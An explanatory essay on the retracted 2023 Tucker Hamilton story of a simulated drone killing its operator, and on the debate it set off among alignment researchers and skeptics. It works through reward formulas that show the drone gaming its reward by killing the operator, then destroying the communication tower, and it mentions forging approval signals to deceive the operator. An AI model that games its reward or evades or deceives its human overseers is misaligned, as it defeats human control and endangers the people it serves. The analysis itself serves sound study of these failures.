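# The Tucker Hamilton drone story in debates over specification gaming and AI risk

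## What Hamilton said and how it was withdrawn, May to June 2023

The Tucker Hamilton drone story is an account of a simulated military drone that killed its own operator to score more points. Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told it at a London conference in May 2023. It reached a mass audience on 1 June, and by the next morning he had said that he misspoke and that the Air Force had never run such a test. The story closely matches a failure that researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) had long warned about, in which a machine follows its instructions to the letter but defeats their purpose. People who worry about such failures have used the story as an illustration, while skeptics have cited its retraction against them. Their dispute raises the question of how much a story about an event that never happened can count as evidence.

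### The story in two stages

Hamilton was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Eddins notes in *At Altitude* that he was also a test pilot and had earlier directed the service's AI program with MIT. He spoke at the Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit, which the Royal Aeronautical Society held at its London headquarters on 23–24 May 2023.

The public knows Hamilton's words through the society's own write-up, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023). The long article covers his talk in a few paragraphs near the end, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, is already here. Hamilton was warning against relying too much on AI, and he gave the drone as an example of the "highly unexpected strategies" that such systems find.

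The drone's mission was to identify and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. It earned points for each site it destroyed. Sometimes the operator told it to leave a site alone, so it didn't earn those points. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said, because the operator was keeping the drone from its objective. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead attacked the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

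Nothing in the quoted passages indicates that the test was imaginary. Hamilton said "We were training it in simulation" and, of the second stage, "We trained the system". Robinson and Bridgewater introduced the passage as an account of "one simulated test". They also called their article a snapshot of two crowded days, so they may have left out a remark presenting the story as hypothetical, but Hamilton did not later complain that they had misquoted him. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) made the claim slightly stronger by reporting that Hamilton said he saw a simulated test. The society's article says that the test "saw an AI-enabled drone tasked with" the mission. Nobody in that article claims to have watched the test, though Hamilton's "we" suggests that he took part.

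### The ideas the story draws on

Hamilton was describing reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical reward for outcomes the designers want. The system tries actions in a simulator and, over many rounds, shifts toward those that earned more reward. It doesn't need to understand its mission or resent its operator to do this. Hamilton said that the drone "started realising" that refusals meant fewer points. In literal terms, the system would have scored higher in rounds where the refusals stopped, and training would have strengthened whatever had stopped them.

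The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into points during training. Hamilton gave no figures, but his first stage amounts to

R = p × N

where N is the number of SAM sites destroyed and p the points for each. Suppose the drone finds ten sites and the operator forbids four of them. An obedient drone scores 6p. A drone that has silenced its operator scores 10p, provided that it may fire when no refusal reaches it (a proviso that alignment writers questioned within days). The trainers' repair adds a penalty:

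R = p × N − c × K

Here K is 1 if the drone kills the operator and 0 if it does not, and c is the penalty for killing the operator. Once c exceeds 4p, killing the operator no longer raises the drone's score. But the formula has no penalty for destroying the tower, and doing so stops the refusals just as well and brings the score back to 10p.

Alignment researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective as written while defeating what its designers intended. When the objective is a reward or score, they also call it reward hacking, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. The designers in the story wanted missile sites destroyed under human control, but they awarded points only for the destruction. Their fix ruled out one bad solution but still allowed another.

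The story also illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and removing interference. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* compared the drone with the "Paperclip Maximizer", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2003. An AI told only to make as many paperclips as possible would seek more resources and remove anyone who got in its way. In Hamilton's story, the goal of destroying missile sites likewise gives the drone a reason to remove the person who can stop it.

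Specification gaming can happen without any such conflict, and much of the drone story's force comes from combining the two. Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons before moving to a think tank, drew the distinction in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023). He said that reinforcement learning agents often do surprising things because they take directions literally or find "hacks in their reward system", but seldom because they have some higher understanding and turn on their controller. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris before the last brick fell so it would never lose.

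### Seven days from summary to correction

The society published its summary on 26 May, and for several days hardly anyone outside the field noticed, according to the chronology in Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI took the …* On 31 May social media accounts began to post screenshots of the passage, many with captions that left out the simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduced one such tweet, which told the whole story in five short sentences without using the word "simulation", although the attached screenshot described a simulation.

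News outlets picked up the story on Thursday 1 June, and Channel 4 collected their headlines. Insider reported that a drone "tried to attack its human operator". Fox News reported that a drone in a simulation killed the operator "before being told it is bad" and then took out a "control tower", which differed slightly from what Hamilton had described. Vice's article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. The Guardian also covered the story, and Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn’t* took Hamilton's retraction from the Guardian's report.

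Vice revised its story three times in less than eleven hours, and its log of the changes is the best record of how quickly Hamilton's account was withdrawn. The original headline described the drone killing its operator, without quotation marks. At 8:37 pm on 1 June the editors put quotation marks around "Kills" in the headline and "killed" in the opening paragraph to stress that no actual person had died. At 12:55 am on 2 June they changed the headline and text again because the Air Force had denied running the simulation. They made the last change at 7:30 am, after the society wrote to them that Hamilton had misspoken. Readers had already shared the earlier versions, and the correction never reached as wide an audience.

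After reporters at Insider asked for confirmation, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the department "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that a sister publication asked Hamilton's test wing for an interview with him on the Thursday and learned that he was unavailable.

Hamilton instead corrected his account through the society. On 2 June Robinson and Bridgewater added a note to their summary, which Sandboxx reprinted in full, and the society announced the updated version on Twitter the same day. In the note, Hamilton "admits he 'mis-spoke'" in his presentation. He said that the Air Force had run no such simulation and that he had been describing a "thought experiment", which came "from outside the military" and rested on what its inventors considered plausible. He added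 that the Air Force had not tested weaponized AI in this way, "real or simulated". He still held that the hypothetical example showed "the real-world challenges posed by AI-powered capability", and said these challenges were why the Air Force was committed to developing AI ethically.

### Explanations that do not quite agree

Stefanek first told Insider that Hamilton's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", which blames whoever repeated him. "Anecdotal" is also an odd word to use, since an anecdote is usually a story about something that happened. The society's correction said that Hamilton misspoke and called the story a thought experiment. Stefanek then adopted that term. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was …* printed the correction and reported that she had "now also" described "a hypothetical thought experiment,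 not a simulation". In her fuller statement to Vice and Full Fact, she said this and repeated her earlier claim about context and anecdote, without reconciling the two.

The phrase "from outside the military" appears only in the correction, not in Stefanek's quoted statements. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, suggested nearly the opposite in mid-June, when he told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment was "an example of DOD taking safety seriously". If an outsider devised it, the department can take credit only for a colonel repeating it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI center, had assumed on first hearing the story that Hamilton meant a seminar exercise in which people around a table work through a "what if". Such an exercise would explain Hamilton's "we" better than a borrowed story does,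 but Shanahan was guessing, and Hamilton has not been quoted as confirming it.

By then an Air Force spokesperson had also told DefenseScoop that the service had clarified Hamilton's statement after "inaccurate reporting". Some of the reporting was careless, but the central quotations in the news stories match those in the society's summary, and Hamilton had already conceded that the mistake was his.

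Nobody identified the source of the thought experiment. The correction gives no person, institution or publication. Full Fact, in an article last updated on 5 June, did not know where outside the military the idea came from. The War Zone was still asking about the context of the thought experiment when it reported the retraction. DefenseScoop's long follow-up, for which the Air Force did not make Hamilton available, gives no source either. A published scenario would have let readers see which assumptions Hamilton had adopted and whether he had changed anything when he retold it.

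A few writers found the retraction hard to believe. Jabberwocking's *When AI goes rogue* pointed out that Hamilton had spoken repeatedly of training and simulation, while the corrected version involves neither. Before the correction, The War Zone questioned how much the headquarters press office would know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton commanded an operations group. That was a fair objection to a denial from headquarters, but it became much weaker once Hamilton, who was in a position to know, issued his own denial. Gizmodo raised the possibility of a cover-up but acknowledged that there was no evidence for one.

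Channel 4 acknowledged that outsiders cannot inspect every simulation the Air Force runs, but the claim had a single source, and he withdrew it. None of the coverage cites a document, a participant or a second witness to a test. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator* (Tuquero, 2023), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the claim false, and that is the reasonable verdict. The awkward wording of the explanations is evidence of a hurried press operation and a loosely told story, but very weak evidence of a hidden experiment.

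### "A plausible outcome"

Hamilton withdrew his claim that the test had taken place but maintained that the scenario was realistic. "We've never run that experiment," he told the society, adding that the Air Force would not need to run it "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* argued that the Air Force's denial missed Hamilton's point. Pentagon policy relied on keeping a human in the loop, and that safeguard does little if the machine can remove the human. On this reading, whether anyone ran a simulation hardly matters, because the danger lies in the kind of system the military is trying to build. Shanahan disagreed, telling DefenseScoop, "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described." He expected the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons to catch anything like it.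 Scharre had been skeptical of the report from the start, but he thought it "a good thought experiment" because systems sometimes behave in surprising ways and he wanted people in the military to try to anticipate that behavior.

Hamilton's published remarks contain no argument that the outcome is "plausible" beyond the story itself. A real test would have shown at least that one system had behaved this way under one set of rules. A thought experiment can persuade only by its reasoning, and this reasoning holds only if a drone with those points and orders would gain something by killing the person who gives the orders.

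## How alignment writers judged the story in its first week

Journalists presented the drone story as a lesson in AI alignment before anyone had confirmed it. Vice called it a worst-case alignment problem in its first version and kept that description through every correction. It also cited Bostrom's paperclip maximizer and a paper co-authored by a researcher with ties to Google DeepMind, which it said "proposed a similar situation". The researchers thought a world-ending catastrophe "likely" if a rogue AI found unintended ways to reach its goal, such as eliminating potential threats and using all available energy. That forecast concerns systems far more capable than a drone's autopilot, so even a real Air Force test would have been weak evidence for it.

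Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* relied on instrumental convergence and placed Bostrom's account of the paperclip machine alongside Hamilton's words. It also added to the story, reporting that the drone had reached its conclusion at several points "in a number of simulations", whereas the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary mentioned only one simulation. Yet the article raised good questions that anyone describing a real test could have answered, such as whether the operator had approved the strike on himself and why nobody had locked the drone out of attacking friendly forces.

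### Suspicion and belief

Some writers whose warnings about AI the story seemed to support wanted it confirmed first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #15* (2023), the 8 June issue of his weekly newsletter on AI, reviews their reactions and his own. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, saw the Vice article just before publishing the previous issue and left it out. He explained on Twitter that he wanted to confirm the details because the story was "too perfect an illustration of the problem". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, also asked for confirmation.

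Some people thought the events were impossible. Others thought something similar could have happened but that Hamilton had misdescribed it or left out an important detail, such as an accidental reward or a scenario rigged to produce the result. A few believed the story, and Mowshowitz names Vice, the financial site Zero Hedge and the newsletter writer Rowan Cheung among them.

The economist Tyler Cowen told his readers not to be "taken in by the b.s." and saw the story's rapid spread as a sign of "motivated belief", a charge other skeptics later developed. He quoted Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, who described "an entire, prepared story as opposed to an actual simulation". Harris said that nobody had trained any models and that the story was evidence only that the Air Force was considering such possibilities. Mowshowitz offers this as an example of people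 who thought they were being smart by spotting a rigged simulation, but Harris had said that there was no simulation at all, which Hamilton then confirmed. His one possible error was crediting the Air Force with the scenario, since the correction traced the idea to someone outside the military.

Two other commentators drew lessons from the story while its status was still unclear. The economist Adam Ozimek took it as good news, because it suggested that the Air Force was rehearsing disasters to prevent them. The journalist Matthew Yglesias observed that the Skynet plot, in which a machine turns on the people who set its goal because they are in its way, is a failure worth worrying about. The retraction weakened Ozimek's argument more, because his evidence of planning was now only a colonel repeating an outsider's idea at a conference. Yglesias's point was about a type of failure and did not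 depend on an Air Force test.

### Mowshowitz's post-mortem

Mowshowitz drew his main lesson from his own mistake. Like many others, he had assumed that the story was based on a contrived and badly described simulation, because otherwise Hamilton had told an outright lie, which nobody was alleging. Having found one catch in the story, he gave too little weight to the possibility that no test had taken place. He advised readers who think they know what the catch is to keep asking whether someone made the whole thing up.

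Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that the story is true as told, a 50% chance that it is based on a real but rigged simulation, and a 30% chance that there was no simulation. Then she notices a detail that can't be right, which rules out the first explanation. If that detail is equally likely under the other two, the 20% should be divided between them in proportion to their original probabilities, which raises the chance of no simulation from 30% to 37.5%. The mistake Mowshowitz describes amounts to giving the whole 20% to the rigged simulation. If implausible details are more common in invented stories than in garbled reports, the chance of no simulation should rise further.

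He did not conclude that people had been right to confidently disbelieve the story from the start. Officers don't normally "misspeak" by describing training runs that never took place, and he had trouble seeing Hamilton's account as anything but a lie. But he also saw little strategic reason for Hamilton to lie.

One reader of the newsletter applied the same caution to the retraction, asking why everyone now assumed that Hamilton had simply misspoken. The reader suggested that ruling out the alternative entirely was much like accepting the original story uncritically. That is a fair warning against certainty, since the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying such a test. But the retraction is still more credible than the original story, because the story's only source had withdrawn it.

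Mowshowitz also addressed people who had called the story fake from the start. He argued that many of them had relied on a detail that was perfectly plausible. Although their verdict was right, they still needed to correct their reasoning, because it would lead them to a wrong verdict next time.

After the retraction, Evan Murphy argued that the outcome remained plausible because specification gaming is a known problem in reinforcement learning. A pseudonymous critic, SHL0MS, replied that it was plausible only if the designers rewarded the drone for killing targets, which made no sense to SHL0MS because a human decided whether to strike and the drone's job was to find targets. Murphy called this a good point, but Mowshowitz disagreed. He argued that designers might sensibly reward the kill, because a drone that earns full marks for finding a target has no incentive to find it in time for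 a shot or to aim well. He thought a drone might well learn to kill the source of a veto if it could fire without explicit approval, provided that the scoring rewarded this, the simulation allowed it, and the system had some way to discover the option.

### Veto or permission

The argument therefore depends on what the drone may do when it receives no order from its operator. A veto design lets it act unless a human says no, while a permission design requires a human to say yes first. Suppose the drone finds ten sites worth 10 points each and the operator refuses three of them. The table shows its score if it obeys, and if it kills the operator or destroys the tower before any order arrives.

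| What the drone does | Veto design, no penalty | Veto design, 50-point penalty for killing the operator | Permission design, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The two veto columns show the drone's scores under the trainers' failed fix, which protected the operator but not the tower. Under the permission design, a drone that receives no message can't fire on any site, so it scores nothing if it loses the operator at the start. If it loses the operator after using all seven approvals, it scores 70, the same as an obedient drone.

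More generally, let v be the number of sites that the operator vetoes, with p again the points for each site and c the penalty, now for any method of stopping the vetoes. Removing the veto pays when

p × v > c

In the example, the vetoed sites are worth 30 points. The drone can't predict how many vetoes will come, and the average over many rounds of training shapes its behavior. A fixed penalty also becomes less effective as missions get longer. With twenty sites and six vetoes, the vetoed sites are worth 60 points, so a drone that takes the 50-point penalty finishes 10 points ahead of an obedient one. A Tom's Hardware reader likewise commented that the drone can soon make up a few lost points with extra kills. Attacking the tower can still raise the drone's score when ammunition is limited. A drone with ten missiles that uses one on the tower can destroy only nine sites, but it scores 90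 points, compared with 70 for an obedient drone.

It is unclear from Hamilton's words whether the drone needed the operator's permission to strike or the operator could only veto a strike. The society's summary gave the human the "final go/no go", and Hamilton said that the operator "would say yes", which suggests permission. He then described an operator telling the drone not to fire, and the drone destroying the tower so that the operator could not stop it, which suggests a veto. A reader of Jabberwocking noticed that killing the operator would prevent approvals as well as vetoes. The account is consistent if the operator first approves a target and may then call off the strike while the drone is on its way. If the operator approves all ten sites and later tries to cancel three, the drone can gain the same 30 points by cutting the link before the cancellations.

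Under a permission design, the drone no longer gains anything by removing the operator, but it might still have a reason to deceive them. It could earn the 30 points for the three refused sites if it obtained approval for them, perhaps by misreporting what its sensors show or forging the operator's signal.

### What the story illustrates

Commentators conflated several ideas that the example helps to separate. The simplest is an incomplete reward. Jabberwocking blamed a single misplaced priority, which made killing missile sites more important than killing operators. But in the first stage of the story, nobody had ranked the two. The score left out the operator's life, so the drone would have killed the operator for a gain of one point.

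Designers could remove the incentive to kill the operator without adding a penalty for doing so. Another reader of Jabberwocking proposed rewarding the drone for accurate information about targets, whatever the operator decided. A veto would not reduce such a drone's reward, although Mowshowitz faulted this kind of scheme for rewarding late finds and missed shots. In a simulator, the trainers could instead list the three forbidden sites in advance and award no points for destroying them. The drone would then earn 70 points whether it obeyed or killed the operator.

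The attack on the operator is also an instrumental step, since it earns no points itself and only clears the way for actions that do. Forever Wars compared the attack on the tower with ordinary tactics against air defenses, in which attackers disrupt the enemy's signals before a bombing run. Fighter pilots would value the same instinct against an enemy. Instrumental convergence is a larger claim about many different goals, so one story about one goal can't establish it. The argument for convergence is that changing the goal would make little difference. For example, a drone that earned points for photographing the sites would have the same reason to cut its link to an operator who sometimes forbade it to take the photographs.

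The trainers' penalty illustrates a problem that Yudkowsky had named the "nearest unblocked strategy" years earlier. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a website that explained alignment ideas, describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts thinking about how to invent a new one. After they forbid it to drug people at all, it considers paying humans to drug them, and later an advertising campaign to make people take heroin voluntarily. Each penalty removes one plan but not the goal that made the plan attractive. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the banned behavior probably earned a high reward, so the AI will often pick the closest behavior that its designers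 still allow, which may be just as dangerous.

Destroying the tower fits this pattern. Tom's Hardware imagined that in later rounds the drone would jam the signal or get outside help to disable the equipment. The trainers could try deducting points whenever the link fails, whatever the cause. But if the drone is allowed to fire without waiting for an answer, it can leave the link intact and still score 100 by shooting before the operator has time to object.

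According to Arbital, the problem should recur when the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the domain is too complicated for designers to list every neighboring option, and the designers have no exact definition of what they want. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer can forbid the center square and be sure that no other square is strategically equivalent. A crude drone simulator might be closer to tic-tac-toe than to a real battlefield, in which case a few penalties could be enough. For richer domains, the entry recommends that AI systems choose only from strategies that people have actively approved. This resembles a design in which the system needs permission for its methods as well as its targets.

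Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the entry that he largely agreed but doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize something and then rule out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason not to build AI that way. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed about whether advanced systems would end up maximizing something even if their designers had meant them to do only what a human overseer would approve. The trainers in Hamilton's story use the method that Christiano thought reasonable people would avoid. Because those trainers never existed, the story is not evidence of how often real trainers would choose that method.

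### What the drone would have needed to learn this

To learn a behavior, a reinforcement learning system needs an incentive for it and also has to come across it during training. On the afternoon of 1 June, users of the forum MetaFilter were already discussing what that would take, in *Wild stuff from this year's Royal Aeronautical Future Combat meeting* (2023), a thread by the user "They sucked his brains out!" One asked why anyone would program a simulator so that destroying the tower stopped the signal. Another replied that nobody codes anything in an AI system, but this confuses the drone, which learns its behavior in training, with the world it trains in, whose rules programmers have to write. Those rules would have to give the operator and the tower positions on the map, let the drone's weapons destroy them, and stop the vetoes once either was gone. The round would also have to continue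 after the operator's death, or the drone would never collect the extra points.

Another MetaFilter user pointed out that a battle simulator has to let friendly equipment blow up, because the enemy may attack it and the drone may aim badly. Mowshowitz thought the tower was an odd thing to include and a reason for more suspicion, but he could see the point of modeling logistics.

The rules for the weapons are harder to explain. A veto has to block the shot or penalize the drone, since otherwise the drone could ignore the operator and collect all 100 points without killing the operator. Yet the drone must also be able to fire on its own side without permission. One MetaFilter user found that combination implausible, and a reader of Jabberwocking doubted that a military drone would lack a system for telling friend from foe, or be allowed to override it.

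The drone would then have to discover that shooting the tower could raise its score. Reinforcement learning systems often start with roughly random moves, which in a simulator might include bombing friendly targets. If the drone chooses among twelve objects (the ten sites, the operator and the tower), a random shot would target the tower one time in twelve. In a realistic landscape with thousands of objects, it would rarely target the tower, and it would have to hit it early enough in a round to block later vetoes and raise its score. Another reader of Jabberwocking wondered how the drone could know what a communication tower is. It wouldn't need to know, but its inputs would have to distinguish the tower from other objects, or training could not reinforce shooting at it. A system that plans ahead using a model of the simulator could find the option by calculation instead of by accident,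 if the model included the link between the tower and the vetoes.

Programmers could build all of this. As Mowshowitz noted when he discussed the tower, they would have most reason to do so if they wanted to test whether a drone would attack its operator. In that case, they would hardly count the attack among the "highly unexpected strategies" that Hamilton was warning about.

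## How skeptics used the retraction

Alignment writers argued over whether a drone could learn to kill its operator. Critics of AI alarm asked why so many people had believed that one already had. Some blamed existing fears about AI. Others thought that talk of human extinction had made false reports harder to recognize, or that invented dangers were drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. These claims often appeared together in one article, but each needs its own evidence.

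### A story that fitted its moment

Castor and Gerard, two journalists best known for criticizing cryptocurrency, wrote on 3 June that Yudkowsky had prepared the press for the story with a March op-ed in Time suggesting air strikes on data centers that run unregulated AI. People more sympathetic to AI safety gave similar explanations for the story's spread. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that "high anxiety might have amplified this story". Scharre thought that a year earlier it would have interested only a few niche communities. Shanahan pointed to an older fear, distrust of the US military's use of AI. He said the retraction made no difference to people who felt this distrust, because they could still tell themselves that the incident could have happened.

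Publishers also had a commercial reason to run the story. dot.LA's *The AI Killer Robots Are Here, According to Lazy Journalists* argued that AI headlines brought in readers, so outlets added AI to everything and checked too little. Its best example is a Fox News report from the same week that compared self-healing artificial skin to the cyborg assassin in *Terminator*. The dot.LA article itself wrongly credits Hamilton with the blog post that Robinson and Bridgewater wrote.

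This account of why people passed the story on is plausible, though nobody has tested it. But people also had an ordinary reason to believe the story, because a professional society had quoted the officer in charge of the Air Force's AI testing. The account also doesn't show whether their fear was justified. People who live beside an active volcano have good reason to fear an eruption, and they too would be quick to repeat a false report of one.

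### Whether talk of extinction clouds judgment

In *The Military AI That Went Rogue (Only It Didn't)*, a WIRED newsletter of 8 June, Knight (2023) asked whether "sci-fi speculation constitutes its own kind of AI safety risk". Experts had been comparing the danger of AI to that of nuclear weapons and pandemics, and he thought such warnings "clearly do not help" people judge wild stories. People who have just heard that AI might end humanity have less reason to doubt a story about a drone killing its operator.

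Knight didn't dismiss this type of failure, and mentioned a boat-racing program that crashed into things because that earned it points. But he also quoted Will Roper, a former Air Force official, who compared the drone's attack to a chess program flipping over the board. Knight wanted more openness about advanced algorithms and better public explanations of the systems that companies and militaries deploy.

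Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky both asked for confirmation, which counts against the claim that the warnings cloud judgment, since the people most absorbed in them should then have been the easiest to fool. Castor and Gerard describe Yudkowsky less kindly, as excited that his own scenario was "suddenly playing out" until Harris corrected him, but he could have been excited and still have asked. Two specialists are also a poor sample, because they know enough about AI to notice what is odd in such a story, and most readers don't. In the message Castor and Gerard quote, Harris added that he knew the team that had supplied the scenario. He didn't name it, but nobody else came as close to identifying the source.

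Gizmodo spread the blame more widely, describing a public conversation that mixed speculative fantasy, Silicon Valley publicity and frightening new technology, and left most people unable to tell them apart. If so, extinction warnings are only one source of the confusion, which would have persisted even if researchers had issued fewer of them.

### Fear as advertising

In Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, the writer Cory Doctorow made the fullest case that such stories serve the AI industry. A drone that works out that its operator is in the way is dangerous, but it is also a very clever weapon, and a buyer may suppose that engineers can remove the fault and keep the cleverness. Doctorow called such stories "criti-hype", the technology critic Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that repeats its target's boasts. Doctorow's earlier example was Facebook, whose critics endorsed its pitch to advertisers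 when they accused it of controlling people's behavior, and paid less attention to its tax avoidance and its purchases of competitors.

He thought that fear of superintelligence helps AI companies in the same way, by supporting their valuations and inviting licensing rules that could shut out open-source rivals. Meanwhile, legislators who worry about robot overlords aren't stopping companies from using software to discriminate in hiring or spy on people. As an example of the harms they had in mind, Castor and Gerard cited the National Eating Disorders Association, which replaced its helpline workers with a chatbot four days after they unionized. The chatbot gave callers damaging advice.

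This is a weak explanation of Hamilton's conduct. Doctorow wrote that Hamilton told the story "because it's got a business-model", but also found it strange that an officer would invent a tale suggesting that his own department should close. Hamilton was warning his audience against relying on AI, and nobody has produced evidence that he was selling it. The broader claim, that attention to imaginary dangers comes at the expense of real ones, could well be true. Testing it would require a record of how journalists or legislators spent their time before and after such scares, and none of these writers offers one.

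Doctorow also accepted that reward hacking happens. He described a Roomba that was programmed to avoid bumping its front sensor and learned to drive backward into the furniture. He concluded that such systems are unfit for serious work, including flying drones. According to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*, TechCrunch similarly told readers to fear the bad judgment of the people who build and deploy AI. For example, a trainer who rewards a dog for biting bad guys, and never shows it anyone else, ends up with a dog that bites everybody. Skeptics of this kind reject the idea of a scheming machine but would still oppose flying Hamilton's drone.

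### Wood's defense of testing

Wood (2023), who studies the ethics of war at Ghent University, argued in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that even if the story were true, a simulated drone attacking its operator would be no reason to abandon autonomous weapons. Militaries run tests to find such behavior before they deploy a system, and a drone that fired on its operator would fail the Pentagon's review. If testers find a fault they can't remove or make safe enough, they can scrap the project.

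Wood feared that public outcry over bad results would teach developers to hide them. He gave the example of six F-22 fighters that lost their navigation, their fuel systems and some of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line in February 2007. They managed to get home, and engineers soon fixed the software. Wood asked readers to imagine that the manufacturer had known about the flaw and expected calls to cancel the aircraft. It could then have quietly kept the planes away from the date line until a war required them to cross it.

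The incentive he describes is real, but the example doesn't demonstrate it. The F-22 flaw appeared in flight, after testing had missed it, and the concealment is imaginary. Tests also reveal only what a simulator allows to happen. If Roper is right that a simulation would give the drone no way to attack its operator, a clean result would be weak evidence about how an aircraft carrying real missiles would behave.

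Wood even saw some promise in the imaginary drone. Two writers at the US Army War College had proposed that an advanced military robot should be able to find new ways of fighting when it is badly organized or equipped for its task. A drone that gets around a limit on its mission nearly meets that test, although its designers would have to rule out attacks on their own side. This concedes a good deal to the people he was answering. If militaries reward systems for getting around obstacles, and the operator's veto is an obstacle to a higher score, the training that produces the skill they want can also lead a system to attack its own side.

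Wood also complained that campaigners kept their demands after the correction. He quoted a statement that the case "nevertheless shows the urgent need for international law on autonomy" to ensure meaningful human control. Wood replied that the drone in the story was under human control, because the operator could stop its attacks. But the drone escaped that control twice, so the campaigners could fairly say that the control wasn't meaningful. Wood is more persuasive when he asks critics to aim at genuine problems instead of "mere hypotheticals", because an invented case can illustrate the need for a law but can't show that the need is urgent.

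### Ackerman's reply

Spencer Ackerman, the national security journalist who writes Forever Wars, published the main reply to the skeptics on 2 June. He argued that the denial missed Hamilton's point because the Pentagon was buying military AI. Hamilton's office existed to bring AI into military systems, and the Pentagon and its suppliers could always cite competition with China as a reason to continue. Ackerman expected the result to be closer to Elon Musk's self-driving cars, which brake when they change lanes, than to Skynet.

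He also accepted much of the skeptics' case. He agreed with Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, that corporate domination of AI is a present danger and that *Terminator* scenarios are no reason to ignore it. He asked only that people leave "at least some space" for the possibility that military AI will cause enormous damage. He argued that both worries concern the same companies and contracts, so attending to one need not mean neglecting the other.

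Since then, at least one military program has gone further than the systems Hamilton described. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a test about two years earlier in which drones attacked anything in a given area. Its source was a senior figure in Ukraine's defense industry, so the report doesn't confirm Ackerman's forecast about the Pentagon. The people who launched the drones had already decided not to require an operator's approval, so the drones didn't have to remove a human from the decision.

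### What a false report can show

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *KILLER ROBOTS ON THE MARCH!!!* (2023) predicted that the debunking would not reach everyone who had seen the original report, and added, "And maybe that's not so bad." It argued that people who believe AI is dangerous may do something to control it. This defends the effects of a false belief but offers no evidence that the danger exists. The effects may not be good either. The post treated it as obvious that programmers should stop an armed robot from attacking its controller, but in Hamilton's story the trainers had tried to do that, and the drone attacked the communication tower.

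Castor and Gerard called the episode "just fiction" in an article that traced all AI doom scenarios to science fiction. They also argued that the technology of 2023 was nowhere near able to destroy humanity, and the retraction didn't affect that argument. They thought the scenario made no sense because nobody would program an AI that way. But designers don't intend specification gaming, and one of the article's readers replied that he had seen a long, well-referenced list of systems that cheated to reach their goals.

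Probability theory gives a way to check both inferences. A report should change the odds that a risk is real according to the rule

new odds = old odds × P(report if the risk is real) / P(report if it is not)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a drone trained as Hamilton described would attack its operator, and a report that one did so in a real test raises her estimate to 60%. When she learns that there was no test, she should go back to 20%. People can make up a story about a real risk as easily as about an imaginary one, so the invented story is almost no evidence either way. She would be wrong to stay at 60%, or to drop to 5% because someone had fooled her.

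Hamilton continued to call the outcome plausible after the retraction. His opinion as an expert could slightly raise a reader's estimate of the risk, though it should count only as much as the reasons behind it. The estimate could also fall slightly if people who warn of the risk keep relying on invented cases, since that may mean real ones are scarce.

### How far the correction travelled

Journalists and fact-checkers responded quickly. Full Fact noted a BBC report in which experts in defense and AI were "very sceptical" of the first accounts. But copies of the earlier versions kept circulating. Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) examined an Instagram post that still showed Vice's original headline after Vice had replaced it with one saying that Hamilton "misspoke". Tuquero's fact-check for PolitiFact addressed an Instagram video posted on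 2 June, the day of the correction, in which a man identified as the YouTuber Philip DeFranco told the story as fact. SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* found that the Serbian broadcaster RTS had repeated the Guardian's first version.

Some outlets added the correction without removing the claim. The Daily Wire's *USAF Chief Says AI-Drone ‘Killed’ Human Operator During Simulation Test* kept its headline and noted Hamilton's clarification at the end. BroBible's *AI Military Drone Attacks Its Human Operator* added an update but still described the story as the paperclip maximizer "in real life".

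Twitter's Community Notes program, formerly called Birdwatch, lets volunteers write corrections to tweets. The site shows a note to everyone only after enough other volunteers have rated it helpful. Birdwatch (2023), an archive of these notes, includes one from early on 2 June that quotes the Air Force's denial. It also includes a note from later that day, on a different tweet, that reads, "No system was trained, no simulation was run." The second note received ten ratings, but its archived status is "needs more ratings", so most people who saw the tweet would not have seen the note.

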